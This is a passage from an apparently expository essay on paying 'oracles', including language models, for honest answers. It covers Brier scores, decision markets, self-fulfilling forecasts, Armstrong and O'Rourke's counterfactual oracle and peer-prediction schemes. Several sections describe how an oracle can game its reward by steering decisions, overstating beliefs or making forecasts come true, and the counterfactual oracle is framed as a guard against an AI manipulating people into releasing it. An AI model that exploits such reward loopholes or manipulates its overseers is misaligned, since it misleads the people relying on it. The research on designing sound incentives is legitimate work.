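For example, if an oracle assigns a probability of 0.3, its expected reward is 0.79 if it reports 0.3, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.3 if it reports 1. Small misreports reduce the expected reward only slightly, because the reduction is the square of the difference between the reported and assigned probabilities. A difference of 0.1 reduces it by 0.01, and a difference of 0.01 reduces it by 0.0001.

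The asker can check a random sample of reports, pay by the Brier score for those, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Honest reports still earn the highest expected payment, but if she checks only 10% of reports, a misreport lowers the expected payment by a tenth as much as it would if she checked them all. The proof requires that the chance of a check not depend on the report, so it fails if the asker learns the truth only after a "yes".

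Errors in the checks also affect the reports. If a check gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the oracle does best by predicting the verdict rather than the true answer. An oracle with a belief of 0.9 then states 0.82. The asker can correct for this if she knows the error rate.

### How many thresholds make one score

The Brier payment is closely related to the payments for abstention. Take the version that pays 1 − t for a correct yes, −t for a false one and 0 otherwise, which makes yes worthwhile when p is above t. Both payments for yes can be written as v − t. Now suppose the asker has not decided on a threshold. She asks the oracle for r, counts it as a yes at every threshold below r, and pays the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The payment is the area under v − t from t = 0 to t = r, which is

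rv − r²/2.

Doubling it gives 2rv − r², and because v is either 0 or 1, this equals

v − (r − v)².

This is the Brier payment with v in place of 1. If the oracle cannot influence whether the claim is true, the change does not affect the best report. Wu and colleagues derived the formula this way, and He and colleagues proved the same equivalence. An oracle paid by the Brier score therefore acts as if it faced a yes/no decision with a randomly drawn threshold that it doesn't know.

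The asker can also weight the thresholds unevenly. Wu and colleagues show that the resulting payment still rewards honesty as long as every range of thresholds has some weight. When they put most of the weight near 0 and 1, they got a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more severely. That score suits an asker whose decisions usually require near certainty.

The extra v in v − (r − v)² matters when the oracle chooses an answer as well as a probability. Here v is 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, r is the oracle's stated probability that the answer is right, and p is the probability it actually believes. Under 1 − (r − v)², an oracle could earn the full payment by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a probability of 0. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model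 that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under v − (r − v)², an honest report earns p² on average, so the oracle gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

### A bonus for reports above one half

An asker who hopes to hear yes might add a bonus b whenever the oracle states a probability above 1/2. An oracle whose belief p is below 1/2 can collect the bonus by stating slightly more than 1/2, but this reduces the rest of its payment by just over (1/2 − p)² on average. It does so if this reduction is less than b, so it overstates every belief between 1/2 − √b and 1/2.

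| Bonus for r above 1/2 | Beliefs the oracle reports as just over 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |

Even a small bonus for reports above 1/2 can distort reports considerably, because small misreports barely reduce the expected payment. A bonus of 0.01 is only 1% of the largest Brier payment, but it lowers the belief needed for a report above 1/2 from 0.5 to 0.4. Punishing reports below 1/2 has the same effect, so the distortion again depends on the gap between how reports above and below 1/2 are treated.

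In the earlier example, an oracle has a belief of 0.9 on 200 questions, 0.3 on 300 and 0.02 on 500. A bonus of 0.05 makes it report just over 1/2 on the 300 questions where its belief is 0.3. An asker who acts on every report above 1/2 then gets 210 extra false positives. A bonus of 0.24 makes the oracle report just over 1/2 on the other 500 questions too. The asker may notice that hundreds of reports are just above 1/2 and none are below it, but she can no longer tell the questions at 0.3 from those at 0.02.

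A bonus that rises smoothly with the report does less harm. If the asker adds b × r, the oracle's best report is p + b/2, capped at 1. Every report below 1 is then too high by b/2, and an asker who knows b can subtract that amount.

### Training models to state probabilities

Researchers have begun to reward language models in this way. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the reward v − (r − v)², and compared it with the original model and with one rewarded only for correct answers. The table gives accuracy, followed by calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems.

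| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0%, error 0.330 | 46.6%, error 0.450 | 29.1%, error 0.632 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 70.5%, error 0.223 | 60.8%, error 0.301 | 36.1%, error 0.560 |
| Rewarded for stated probabilities | 75.5%, error 0.032 | 62.1%, error 0.077 | 39.5%, error 0.177 |

Rewarding stated probabilities greatly reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. On BeyondAIME, the small model's calibration error was close to that of GPT-5, which had an error of 0.160 and solved 68% of the problems. The comparison somewhat favors the small model because the researchers trained it to state its confidence but only prompted GPT-5 to do so.

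The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, which doesn't test mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. The trained model got 5.8% of the questions right, so it was still far too confident. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.098 on the same questions.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model for a probability for each step of a solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Multiplying these probabilities to get an overall confidence gave the model a misleading incentive. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step has an overall confidence of only 11%, which looks reasonable even though the confidence in each step is much too high. Using the lowest probability instead encouraged the model to identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging each step, the calibration error was 0.258 for the lowest probability,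 0.311 for the product and 0.456 for the original model.

A study by He and colleagues compared rewarding stated probabilities with training on stated thresholds. For the first, they used RLCR, an earlier method with the same reward of v − (r − v)², and counted an answer as an abstention if its stated probability was below the threshold. Each answer scored 1 − t if correct, −t if wrong and 0 if it was an abstention, where t is the threshold. The scores below are averages over thresholds from 0 to 0.9 on eight pooled sets of questions.

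| Training | 4B: accuracy when it must answer | 4B: score | 30B: accuracy when it must answer | 30B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 58.2% | 0.167 | 64.0% | 0.195 |
| Stated probabilities (RLCR) | 57.4% | 0.235 | 64.2% | 0.236 |
| Stated thresholds | 57.4% | 0.214 | 64.1% | 0.261 |

Both methods beat ordinary training with almost no loss of accuracy, but neither was consistently better than the other. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The 4B model's results also suggest that RLCR kept it from stating 90% confidence even on easy arithmetic problems, though it got 93% of them right. RLCR models stated their probabilities only in tenths, so an asker could not usefully set a threshold of 0.85.

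### Rational proofs

Payment for probabilities can also replace a proof when no short proof is known. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) considered an oracle that acts only to maximize its expected payment, and showed how an asker can get the answer to a hard counting problem from it without seeing a proof.

Suppose the asker wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ assignments of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfy a formula. The oracle states a fraction r. The asker then picks one assignment at random, tests whether it satisfies the formula, and pays the oracle according to the Brier score. The chance that a random assignment satisfies the formula equals the true fraction, so an oracle that knows this fraction maximizes its expected payment by stating it.

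Take the earlier formula:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Two of the formula's eight assignments satisfy it, so the honest report is 0.25. An oracle that claims three of eight is off by 1/8, and its payment is on average 1/64 lower than for the honest report. The asker tests only one assignment and never needs to count the satisfying ones herself.

The difficulty is that this loss is tiny. Miscounting by one assignment out of 2ⁿ changes the fraction by 2⁻ⁿ. The Brier score squares that error, so the expected loss is only 4⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million with 10 variables and 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ with 100. An oracle with any reason to save computation would rather estimate. If it tested a million random assignments and stated the share that worked, its expected loss would be at most 0.00000025 more than with an exact count.

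An estimate is enough for an asker who wants a rough fraction, but not for one who needs to know whether any solution exists. If the oracle claims there is one, she can demand to see it. If it reports zero when there is exactly one, her random test will almost certainly miss the solution, and the oracle's expected loss is only 4⁻ⁿ. With 100 variables, she would have to multiply the payments by more than 10⁶⁰ to raise that expected loss to one unit.

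## When only a yes is ever put to the test

Paying an oracle for its stated probability rewards honesty only if the asker is equally likely to learn the truth whatever the oracle says. Many practical questions don't meet this condition. If she asks whether a new treatment will work and the oracle says yes, she runs a trial and finds out. If it says no, she drops the treatment and never learns whether the oracle was right.

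### Three ways to pay for the advice

Suppose a trial always reveals whether a treatment works. The asker could pay R for a successful trial and nothing otherwise. An oracle that believes the treatment works with probability p then expects pR from saying yes and 0 from saying no, so it says yes whenever p is above zero. It will recommend a trial with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because only the asker loses anything if the trial fails.

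She could also charge F for a failed trial. By the general threshold rule, yes then pays better than no when

p > F / (R + F).

If she adds a flat payment of N for every no, the threshold rises to

(F + N) / (R + F).

Punishing every no lowers the threshold instead, just as it did when the asker checked yeses at random.

The table applies these rules to the earlier oracle, whose belief is 0.9 on 200 questions, 0.3 on 300 and 0.02 on 500. Each question is now about whether a treatment works, and about 280 of the 1,000 treatments do.

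| Payments | Threshold | Trials | Failed trials | Working treatments never tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 720 | 0 |
| R = 10, F = 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| R = 10, F = 10, N = 5 | 0.75 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| R = 10, F = 10, N = 9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 280 |

In the last row, a trial that is 90% likely to succeed earns the oracle 8 on average, so the oracle says no and gets a guaranteed 9.

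The asker can count the failed trials but not the untried treatments that would have worked. In the last row she sees no errors. Under all these rules, the oracle earns the same for a no whether or not the treatment would have worked. If a model that learns from its rewards wrongly expects some kind of treatment to fail, it says no, no trial follows, and nothing corrects the mistake.

Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the asker runs a trial only when the stated probability, r, is above 1/2. She pays nothing if there is no trial, and after a trial she makes the Brier payment, 1 − (r − v)², where v is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An oracle that is sure a treatment is useless earns nothing by admitting it, but about 0.75 by stating a probability just over 1/2. If she pays −(r − v)² after a trial instead, an unsure oracle expects to lose from any trial,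 so it never states more than 1/2.

These two payments differ only by a constant, which would not matter if she always learned the truth. A constant of 1/4 works better than the one in either payment. The oracle then states its real belief when it is above 1/2 and gains nothing by exaggerating when it is below. But it still has no reason to distinguish a belief of 0.4 from 0.01, since both lead to no trial and no payment.

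### Choosing between options

Another problem arises when the asker has several treatments and tries only the one with the best forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first formalised the problem in 2010. Treatment A has a 50% chance of working and treatment B has a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both honestly, the asker tries A, and the payment of 1 − (r − v)² averages 0.75. If the oracle instead reports 20% for A and still reports 25% for B, the asker tries B, and the payment averages about 0.81.

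The oracle gains because B's result is easier to predict. Its forecast for B is accurate and nobody tests its forecast for A, so an asker who compares forecasts with results finds nothing wrong, even though she has used the worse treatment.

The same difficulty affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose between options. Forecasters predict how each option would turn out, and the decision maker picks the one she prefers. She pays forecasters for improving on earlier predictions and cancels the payments for predictions about options she rejects.

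In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. A forecaster believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If he reports them honestly, the manager hires B, and the forecaster earns nothing because he has not improved B's forecast. If he pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, and the forecaster is paid for correcting A's forecast.

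Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy in such a market if the decision maker always takes the top-rated option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same failure for deterministic decision rules, which involve no randomness. But according to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm also found that suitable payments can lead a single forecaster to reveal the best option.

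### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing each payment by that chance. If the decision maker takes an option with probability d and its forecast would normally earn s, the forecaster's expected payment for it is d × (s/d) = s. This doesn't depend on d, so the forecaster can't raise it by changing the decision.

The asker with a single treatment can use the same method. Suppose she tests every yes and 5% of noes, and normally pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. She multiplies the payment for a tested no by 20. An oracle with belief p then expects 2p − 1 from yes and 0.05 × 20 × (1 − 2p), or 1 − 2p, from no. The threshold is 1/2, as it would be if she tested every answer.

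The oracle says no to 800 of the 1,000 treatments, so she runs about 40 trials against its advice. About 5 of these will succeed, so she can estimate that it has wrongly rejected around 100 treatments. The table shows the cost of testing noes at different rates. The last column gives the standard deviation of the oracle's payment for one no when its belief is 0.02.

| Chance of testing a no | Payment for a tested no | Trials against advice | Standard deviation of payment |
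|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±1 | 800 | 0.3 |
| 5% | ±20 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 1% | ±100 | 8 | 10.0 |

Fewer trials therefore mean more variable payments. The oracle's average payment is 0.96 in every row, but at a 1% testing rate it receives nothing 99 times in 100. The proof assumes a forecaster who cares only about the average, and a risk-averse one might avoid answering no because of the variability.

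Chen and colleagues prove that if a decision maker is certain to reject some option, no payment scheme can make honesty a forecaster's uniquely best policy. His belief about that option has no effect on his expected payment, so he has no financial reason to report it accurately. Chen and colleagues also show that the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as any option's chance of being chosen approaches zero.

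She must therefore choose each option with a probability of at least the largest payment before scaling divided by her budget. Suppose she has ten treatments and could owe at most 1 for each before scaling. With a budget of 100, each treatment needs at least a 1% chance, so she can choose the best one up to 91% of the time. With a budget of 20, each needs at least 5%, and the best gets at most 55%. The scheme cannot work with a budget below 10, because the minimum chances would add up to more than 100%.

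The decision maker must also be willing to follow the random choice. Chen and colleagues say it is "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring the slower developer to keep the forecasts honest. If forecasters expect her to ignore the random choice, the incentive to lie returns. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a related outcome that she can observe whichever option she chooses. For treatments, this could be the result of a laboratory test run on every candidate. She can then always choose the option that looks best, but the payments reward honesty only about the laboratory result, which may be a poor guide to how patients respond.

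### Paying the oracle from the result

Another approach is to pay the oracle in proportion to what the asker gains from her decision. In the example with two treatments, she could pay 1 if the treatment she tries works and 0 if it doesn't. Steering her to A earns the oracle 0.5 on average and steering her to B earns 0.25, so it has no reason to mislead her about which is better. The payment must reflect her losses as well as her gains. Paying only for success led the oracle to recommend every trial because the payment left out the losses from failure.

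This payment rewards a good recommendation but not an accurate probability. The oracle could state 99% for A and earn the same 0.5. Boeken and colleagues show that the asker can add a small payment for accuracy if she knows that the options' expected values differ by at least some minimum amount. Here the difference is 0.25, so she could add 0.2 × (1 − (r − v)²). The oracle then earns 0.65 on average by being honest and about 0.41 by steering her to B. Its forecast for the treatment she doesn't try can still be wrong, as long as it doesn't change her choice.

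Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the advantage of predictable options. The expected Brier loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and the p(1 − p) term is lower for B than for A even when both forecasts are perfect. If the asker observes at least two results for each treatment she uses, she can estimate this term and subtract it. Any accurate forecast then has an expected loss of zero, so the oracle no longer gains by steering her to B. However, it still isn't penalized for doing so unless she sometimes tries both treatments.

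### Answers that change the truth

An answer can also affect the event it describes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction causes investors to lose confidence, and the company fails as a result.

Suppose the chance of bankruptcy is 5% if the oracle says "no" and 60% if it says "yes". Both answers are honest, since each reports what the oracle would consider more likely after giving it. If the asker pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, "no" earns 0.9 on average and "yes" earns 0.2, so the oracle says "no". A bonus of 1 for every "yes" raises its average to 1.2. The oracle then says "yes", and the company probably fails. If it does, an asker who looks for false positives won't find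 one, because the bonus led the oracle to make its own answer true.

Other answers make themselves false. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, neither a high nor a low forecast of Covid-19 cases can be right. A high forecast leads the government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, and a low forecast leads to no distancing and many cases.

Proper scoring rules can make matters worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* considers a newspaper's AI system that states a probability r that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

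r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

If the system forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the actual chance will equal the forecast. The system is paid 1 − (r − v)², where r is the forecast and v is 1 if a run happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, it earns 0.91 by forecasting 10% or 90%, and 0.76 by forecasting 60%. But it earns about 0.95 by forecasting 100%, which raises the chance of a run to nearly 95%, even though a forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe.

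The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and best-paid. With the Brier score, the size of the error depends on the oracle's influence. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be exactly right, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The oracle earns the most on average by stating about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. It overstates because a more extreme forecast makes the result more predictable.

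If the asker knows a limit on the oracle's influence, she can choose a scoring rule for yes/no questions that brings this error as close to zero as she likes. But the rule must weight accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and the oracle may still prefer one accurate forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error for every kind of influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation through yes/no forecasts, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

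A developer can instead change how the system learns. She treats the observed outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then observes the result of the new forecast and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the process settles on a forecast that comes true, without favouring the one that earns the highest reward. The forecast it reaches can depend on where training started, so a system trained this way could still settle on the 90% chance of a bank run.

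Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as the number of Covid-19 cases with distancing and the number without it. Both forecasts can be correct even when no single forecast could be, provided the forecasts affect cases only through the decision about distancing. But the government will make only one decision, so the asker will again be paying for a forecast she can't test.

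### An oracle paid only when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for influencing events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for a highly intelligent oracle that might manipulate its readers into releasing it from confinement. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next:

- **Usually, people read the answer.** The oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone sees it.
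- **Occasionally, an erasure occurs.** Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the truth and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

Since the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, it does best to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. It can't earn a reward by forecasting a bankruptcy and thereby causing it.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the counterfactual oracle with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. An ordinary question-answering system has an arrow from its answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to its reward, so it has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. When people read its answer, its reward is always 0, so the second arrow disappears and the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.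 When nobody reads its answer, the first arrow disappears because the answer can't affect the world.

This argument holds only if the oracle gets the same reward for every answer that people read. If an asker rewards a yes when she reads it, the oracle again has an incentive to influence what she does. A bonus for yes after erasures still lowers the oracle's threshold for answering yes, because the design addresses the oracle's influence on events rather than the payment gap. The automatic system must also resist manipulation, since it still receives the erased answers.

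### Questions the counterfactual oracle cannot serve

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a limit of the design with the question "will this medical treatment work". The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. If the asker runs trials only when she reads a yes, an erased answer leads to no trial, and the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. She must therefore test the treatment after every erasure, whatever the oracle advised. With a 5% erasure rate and 1,000 treatments, she would run about 50 trials, about 40 of them against the oracle's advice. That is the same number as under Chen and colleagues' repair, so the design still requires testing treatments that the oracle said wouldn't work.

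The design also gives the wrong forecast when the asker wants to know what will happen after people hear the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 if a prediction of 6 is made public. The only public prediction that would come true for that company is 10.5. As training continued, the network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw, but not for predictions that people saw.

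After an erasure, the asker must go without an answer, even if she needs one urgently, because she must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expects her to do so, it will predict a world in which she reads the second oracle's answer, and its own answer will no longer describe what would happen without any oracle's influence.

For some questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest letting people read every answer but limiting the oracle to a short list of safe ones. To find out which research project deserves funding, for example, the asker could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. She wouldn't have to test every project. But this method works badly if an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, as with the forecast of bankruptcy.

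None of these designs helps if the correct answer becomes known too late. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking an oracle how to solve climate change so that the Earth has a healthy climate in 100 years. The asker could in principle follow the advice for a century and then reward the oracle, but this would probably be too slow for training, and following bad advice for that long would be very harmful.

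## When no one can check the answer: paying by comparison with other answerers

Sometimes the asker will never learn the truth. She may have thousands of student essays to grade, or want an opinion on a theory that nobody can yet test. Penalties can't deter a false yes that nobody can check, but she can ask a second answerer the same question and pay both based on how their answers compare.

### Payment for agreement

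The simplest scheme pays each answerer 1 if their answers match and 0 if they differ. *Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) calls this output agreement. Two answerers who always say yes, without doing any work, match every time, so each earns the maximum of 1 per question. Two honest answerers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so each earns an average of 0.82 per question.

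Neither member of that pair can gain by switching to honest answers while the other keeps saying yes. If the true answer to 20% of the questions is yes, an honest oracle that knows every answer matches its partner on only those 20%.

The asker has not rewarded yes here, and the pair would earn just as much by always saying no. Their choice depends on what each expects the other to say. Two language models that already tend to say yes are likely to settle on yes, and training can strengthen the tendency. If each says yes 60% of the time whatever the question, a yes matches the other's answer 60% of the time and a no only 40%, so training on agreement makes yes more likely.

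Paying an oracle for agreeing with its partner can also punish it for knowing more than the partner does. Suppose the oracle has found a security flaw that its partner would find only 40% of the time, and the partner says no when it finds nothing. If a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0, the oracle earns 0.4 on average by saying yes and 0.6 by saying no, so it does best to deny the flaw.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no knowledge

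Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to stop paying for blind agreement. They had in mind websites that ask many non-experts to label images, and online courses in which students grade one another. Each person answers several questions and shares only some of them with any one partner. The simplest version of the scheme has three steps:

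1. The asker picks a question that both answered. The oracle gains 1 if the two answers match.
2. She picks a second question that only the oracle answered and a third that only the partner answered. The oracle loses 1 if those two answers match.
3. She repeats this for the oracle's other questions, using each of its answers once in a penalty.

Answers to different questions can match only by chance or because both answerers favor the same answer. The penalty therefore cancels the reward for agreement that the pair would reach without looking at the questions. The table assumes that the true answer is yes for 20% of the questions.

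| What both answerers do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say yes at random 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Answer honestly, right 90% of the time | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Answer honestly, always right | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

The 68% in the last row is the chance that two unrelated questions both have the answer yes (0.2²) or both have the answer no (0.8²). In general, if the base rate is z and both answerers are right with probability a, each earns an average of

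2 × (2a − 1)² × z × (1 − z).

(The printed formula omits the factor of 2, although earlier steps of the proof imply it.) The payment shrinks when nearly all answers are the same. At a base rate of 1%, two perfectly informed answerers earn about 0.02 per question. If investigating a question costs each of them 1, the asker must multiply payments by more than 50 to make honest work worthwhile.

Always saying yes is still stable under this scheme, because an oracle whose partner always says yes earns 0 whatever it does. But both oracles now earn more if they both work honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small chance of meeting a trusted, honest partner makes honesty essentially the only stable outcome, if the payments are large enough to cover the effort. For example, if 5% of partners are trusted and perfectly informed and the rest always say yes, an equally well-informed oracle earns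 0.016 per question by being honest and 0 by always saying yes.

A bonus for saying yes can undo the repair. With a perfectly informed, honest partner and a base rate of 20%, an oracle that knows the answer is no loses 0.4 on average by saying yes, so any bonus above 0.4 makes it lie. If only 5% of partners are honest, that threshold falls to 0.02. If every partner already says yes, any bonus makes the oracle lie.

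The proof also requires that everyone be right at least half the time and that partners not collude. The asker can discourage collusion by hiding who is paired with whom. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening people with questions whose answers are known, but consider it too wasteful to use them throughout.

### A yes that means "more likely than usual"

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each answerer forms a yes-or-no judgement and can only report it, reverse it or ignore it. An oracle that assigns probability p to "yes" has more choices, and the scheme doesn't lead it to say yes exactly when p is above one half.

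Let u be the chance that the partner says yes to this question, given what the oracle knows, and let U be the share of all questions to which the partner says yes. Saying yes instead of no raises the oracle's expected reward for matching by u − (1 − u), or 2u − 1. It also raises the expected penalty by 2U − 1. The net gain from yes is therefore

2(u − U).

The oracle does best to say yes whenever its partner is more likely than usual to say yes. If the partner's answers follow the truth with independent errors, this happens exactly when p is above the base rate.

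The earlier oracle's belief is 0.9 on 200 questions, 0.3 on 300 and 0.02 on 500. The base rate is 28%, so the oracle also says yes to the 300 questions at 0.3. It produces 230 false positives, compared with 20 at a threshold of one half. If yes is the usual answer, the scheme has the opposite effect. At a base rate of 90%, an oracle says no to claims it thinks are 85% likely to be true. An asker can still use these answers if she reads yes as "more likely than the average question" rather than "probably true".

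### Paying for information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why the subtraction works and extends it to questions with more than two answers. Its method pays each answerer for mutual information, a measure of how much one person's answers reveal about another's. Always saying yes, or randomly changing some answers, can only reduce this information, a result known as the data processing inequality.

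Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is one such measure when answerers are honest. With a base rate of 20%, two perfectly informed answerers both say yes to 20% of questions and both say no to the other 80%. If they answered independently at the same rates, they would both say yes to 4%, both say no to 64% and differ on 32%. These figures differ from the first set by 16, 16 and 32 points. Half the total is 32 points, which gives the payment of 0.32.

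Kong and Schoenebeck's general scheme makes answering honestly at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other answerers do, if the number of questions is very large. Their proof assumes that the questions are alike beforehand and arrive in random order, so an answerer can tell them apart only by what she learns about their answers.

No scheme of this kind can rule out everyone swapping yes and no. Reversed answers are just as informative about each other as honest ones, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that an asker who doesn't know the answerers' prior beliefs cannot make honesty pay strictly more than swapping. An asker who expects 20% yeses and gets 80% may notice the swap, but if she expects 50%, the swap doesn't change the share of yeses, and she would need a question with a known answer to detect it.

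Goel and colleagues describe another scheme that pays more for matching on a rare answer. If other people say yes to 20% of questions, a match on yes earns 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, while a match on no earns 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A mismatch costs 1. If everyone always says yes, a match earns 1/1 − 1 = 0.

### Lazy voters on blockchains

A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, can pay out an insurance claim automatically but cannot verify whether the damage occurred. Some systems therefore ask members of the public to vote "True" or "False" and pay those who side with the majority. *On Public Decentralized Ledger Oracles via a Paired-Question Protocol*, by Merlini, Veira and colleagues, describes the resulting "lazy equilibrium", in which every voter gives the same answer to every question and collects the reward.

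Two earlier designs tried to prevent this. ASTRAEA adds a second group of voters who stake larger deposits and lose them if the two groups disagree. It pays for True and False from separate funds, so if most results are True, the True fund runs down and False becomes more attractive. But this works best when about half the statements are true. SHINTAKU gives each voter two random statements and pays only if her answers differ. A voter can then investigate the first statement and give the opposite answer to the second without reading it. According to Merlini and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong vote must be at least twice the reward to deter this.

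In one design, each question appears twice, once as a statement and once as its negation, such as "Team X won" and "Team X did not win". Each voter sees one version at random. If the majorities for the two versions give opposite answers, voters in the majority gain and those in the minority lose. If both majorities say True, nobody earns anything and the person who submitted the pair loses a deposit.

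| How everyone votes | "Team X won" | "Team X did not win" | Do voters earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always True | True | True | No |
| Honestly, when Team X lost | False | True | Yes |
| True for the positive statement, False for the negation | True | False | Yes, whatever happened |

The last row shows a weakness that Merlini and colleagues acknowledge. Voters who can tell which statement is the positive one can say yes to every claim and no to every negation, earning large rewards without knowing anything. Careful wording can make the positive statement harder to identify, but this is difficult for a question such as "does this program contain a flaw?"

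In *Truthful Decentralized Blockchain Oracles* (2021), Cai, Irtija and colleagues point out two more weaknesses. Voters who think they are in the minority do better to vote against their own opinion. With a reward and penalty of 1, a voter who gives her view a 30% chance of winning expects to lose 0.4 by voting honestly and gain 0.4 by voting the other way. People can also vote under several false identities at no extra cost. In one of Merlini and colleagues' calculations with 30 voters, 15 attackers are enough to guarantee a wrong result.

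Cai and colleagues propose asking each voter for an answer and a forecast of how many others will say True. A voter scores well if her forecast is accurate and close to the forecasts of people who gave the same answer. They prove that answering honestly is a voter's best strategy if everyone else is honest and all voters start from the same beliefs. In their calculations, honesty remains the best strategy as long as some voters are not lazy. But they assume that half the lazy voters always say True and half always say False, so the two habits balance out. They did not test what happens when lazy voters share a habit of saying True.

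These designs have had little practical testing. Goel and colleagues ran output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and the rare-answer scheme on a blockchain test network, but they simulated the answerers and measured computation rather than honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needed the most computation because the program must track which questions each pair of answerers does not share.

### Peer comparison for language models

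Language models usually give long answers, which rarely match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead measure how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely the second answer is before and after it sees the first. The first model's score is

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

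If seeing the first answer doubles the probability the expert assigns to the second, the first answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on peer scores also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged each answer directly.

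The scores were less reliable for single answers. In another test, the researchers told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive. The honest copy scored higher 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the models, where chance would give 50%. Peer scores also correlated only weakly with correctness. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger one. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge correlated better with correctness, at 0.24.

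The relationship between peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject. Across sets of questions, average peer scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (correlation 0.80), were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02) and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56). An asker who pays by peer score could therefore reward good reasoning in one subject and errors in another.

### Paying one answerer to say no

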